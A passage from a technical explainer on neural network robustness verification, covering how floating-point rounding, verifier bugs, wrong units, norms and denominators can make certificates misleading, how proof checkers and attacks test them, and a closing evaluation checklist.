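Linear bounds can lose far more certificates. Murray also tested GPUPoly, which computes bounds of the CROWN type and accounts for rounding at every step. On the CIFAR-10 network, the share of inputs that GPUPoly proved both robust and correctly classified fell from 41.26% to 0.02% when it used single precision for its analysis. In double precision, neither tool lost any certificates by accounting for rounding. In half precision (16 bits), neither could certify any inputs. Running the network in double precision is thus the simplest way to keep the certificates, if the extra computation is acceptable.

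Claiming a slightly smaller ε than the verifier checked is not a safe substitute. Jia and Rinard warn that proving robustness at 0.1 and claiming it at 0.09999 guarantees nothing, because the rounding error has no fixed relation to that difference. They suggest another remedy, quantised networks, which restrict weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps so that small errors round away and every implementation gives the same result.

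One could also verify the program code itself, with its exact floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict for 11% of the examples and a wrong one for 3%.

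### Bugs in the verifier

Software bugs in a verifier are hard to notice because a false certificate looks like a success. If one verifier proves a property that no other tool can prove or refute, nobody can tell from the results whether that verifier is stronger or has a bug. In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou reported proofs of every property in a benchmark of vision transformers. No tool had found a counterexample, but Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

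To build *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points inside the balls of certain inputs while classifying the surrounding points correctly. They kept the 206 cases in which neither AutoAttack nor PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps found a counterexample. Each case still contains a planted counterexample, so a verifier that certifies any of these inputs has a bug.

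Three well-known verifiers have given false certificates. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did so on two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces small windows of values with their averages. Both tools relied on the same library, auto_LiRPA, which wrongly treated the step between windows as equal to their width. Its developers have since fixed the error. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false certificates on one tanh network and two vision transformers.

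None of the tested verifiers gave a false certificate on the ReLU networks with only convolutional and fully connected layers. This is some reassurance about the standard dual bound, although the networks were small. The pooling bug shows that agreement between two tools is weak evidence that a certificate is correct if the tools share code.

The competitions rely heavily on agreement between tools. When tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. A false proof therefore earns points as a correct one would if no tool produces a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* lists 955 incorrect results for Agate, an early prototype, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. These totals include missing counterexamples, so they are not counts of false proofs.

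Since 2026, the organisers have also required a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the allowed range. In earlier years, they accepted inputs slightly outside it, so a proof and a "counterexample" for the same question could both count as correct.

### Certificates that others can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Duality makes it possible to check a proof of robustness almost as directly. The certificate for network B came from splitting on $h_2$. In the harder of the two cases, where $h_2 \ge 0$, the margin is

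$$z_1 - h_2 + 2.1 = 1 \cdot (z_1 - h_1) + 2 \cdot (x_2 + 1) + 0.1.$$

Neither bracket can be negative, so the margin is at least 0.1. The multipliers 1 and 2 are dual variables, and a reader needs only these to check this case. It doesn't matter how the verifier found them or whether it has bugs elsewhere.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) applies this idea to a whole search. The verifier records a proof tree with the same splits as its search and stores a vector of multipliers at each leaf. An independent checker then does the following:

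1. It confirms that the root of the tree describes the right network and the right question.
2. It confirms that the two branches of every split together cover all cases.
3. It confirms that every tightened bound follows from earlier constraints by a permitted rule.
4. At each leaf, it adds up the constraints with the stored multipliers and confirms that they contradict each other.

For network B, assuming a margin of at most zero leads to the contradiction 0.1 ≤ 0 in the case where $h_2 \ge 0$. The multipliers that produce this contradiction are called a Farkas vector, after the theorem that guarantees they exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) points out that the same result can have several valid proofs.

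The same reasoning should work for the dual network, since its variables are also multipliers for linear constraints. The certificate would contain the slopes α and any multipliers for splits and cuts. Rounding these numbers does not invalidate the bound as long as they stay within their permitted ranges. A checker could recompute the other coefficients in exact arithmetic, but it would also have to check the pre-activation bounds layer by layer.

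The checker can itself have bugs. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a checker whose core is formally proved correct in the Imandra theorem prover, which reduces this risk. Proof trees can also become very large, and no method can always produce short proofs unless NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Even a correct proof of this kind describes the network in real arithmetic, so rounding during execution must be handled separately. The organisers of the 2026 competition describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal.

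### Units, ranges and denominators

A valid certificate can still mislead if its radius is reported in the wrong units. Many programs subtract an average from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation $s$ before the first layer, so a change of ε in the raw pixel becomes ε/$s$. If $s$ is 0.25 and the program applies ε = 8/255 after this step, it allows raw changes of only 2/255. On CIFAR-10, this mistake would make an ordinary result at 2/255 look like a record at 8/255. A certified accuracy far above every published figure is a reason to check the units first.

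The norm matters as much as the units. Murray's MNIST certificates use ε = 0.3 in the Euclidean norm. The largest box centred on the image that fits inside this Euclidean ball allows each of the 784 pixels to change by only $0.3/\sqrt{784} \approx 0.0107$, so these certificates are not comparable with certificates for the box-shaped ball with ε = 0.3.

Clipping to the valid pixel range also changes the ball. With ε = 0.1, a black MNIST pixel (value 0) can range from −0.1 to 0.1, or from 0 to 0.1 if the program excludes impossible values, as Jia and Rinard do. A certificate for the full ball also covers the clipped one, but the reverse is not true. An attack and a certificate must use the same set, or the attack error could exceed the certified error without any bug.

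Certified accuracy can change by many points depending on which inputs are tested and how they are counted. If the true certified accuracy is 60%, a random sample of 100 images has a 95% sampling range of about ten points either way, compared with about one point for the full 10,000 images. Some reports also count inputs whose prediction is stable but wrong. On HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset, Murray's real-arithmetic check certified 82.88% of inputs, but the network classified only 71.91% correctly, and 62.69% were both certified and correctly classified.

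Inputs on which the verifier timed out have no certificate and should count as uncertified, as they do in Kaulen's 2026 benchmark. Excluding them from the denominator would raise the certified accuracies of the benchmark's standard and wide CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 to 70.7% and 70.4%, shrinking the gap between them from almost six points to 0.3.

Estimates from random projections are not certificates, and neither are those from the verifier NNV's optional mode for large networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees.

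### Attacking the certified inputs

The simplest way to test a certificate is to attack the certified input. If the attack finds a misclassified point inside the ball, the certificate is false for the network as it runs. The attack should use the deployed program on the deployed hardware, since a separate copy may round differently. One should also check in exact arithmetic that the point lies in the ball, as Murray did for every reported pair.

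An attack can disprove a bound without finding a misclassification, since no valid bound can exceed a margin that an attack has reached. If a program reported $J = 0.3$ for network B, the margin of 0.1 that PGD reaches would show that the bound is wrong, even though the network classifies that input correctly. Pre-activation bounds can be checked in the same way, by running many random inputs from the ball and seeing whether any neuron's input falls outside its bounds. The verifier ACT, which competed in 2026, includes a check of this kind for finding errors in verifiers. Differences of about one part in a million may be rounding, but larger ones point to a bug or a mismatch in units.

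If the attack fails, the certificate may still be false. Zhou and colleagues' planted points withstood far stronger attacks than most evaluations use.

### What a correct certificate leaves open

A certificate for the ε-ball gives no protection against some harmless-looking changes, because they lie far outside the ball. Shifting a sharp white stroke on a black background by one pixel changes some pixels from 0 to 1, ten times as much as ε = 0.1 allows. A small rotation does the same near the edges of a digit.

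Verifiers can handle other sets of inputs if someone describes them mathematically. The MetaRoom benchmark in the 2026 competition covers small movements of a camera in indoor scenes. It computes the range of every pixel's value over the movement, and the verifier's task is to prove that the predicted object stays the same. But the movements are tiny, for example 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees.

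The proof also doesn't establish that the label is correct throughout the ball. If a test image of a 7 is mislabeled as 1 and the network robustly answers 1, the evaluation counts this as a certified success. If the true class changes somewhere inside the ball, as it does for some of the attacked horse pictures, a certificate proves that the network misclassifies the inputs whose class has changed.

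### A short checklist

- **Ball:** Does the report give the norm, ε in raw pixel units and the rule for clipping, and did the attack use the same set?
- **Count:** How many inputs did the test include, how did the evaluators choose them, and do misclassified inputs and timeouts count as uncertified?
- **Bound:** Did the final evaluation compute a guaranteed bound or an estimate?
- **Arithmetic:** Does the proof cover rounding at the precision and on the hardware where the network will run?
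- **Weights:** Did a trusted party train the network?
- **Software:** Has the verifier passed tests with planted counterexamples for the same types of layer, and can an independent checker confirm its proofs?
- **Attack:** Did a strong attack on the certified inputs find any point with a margin below the reported bound?
- **Use:** Are the changes that matter in practice inside the ball?
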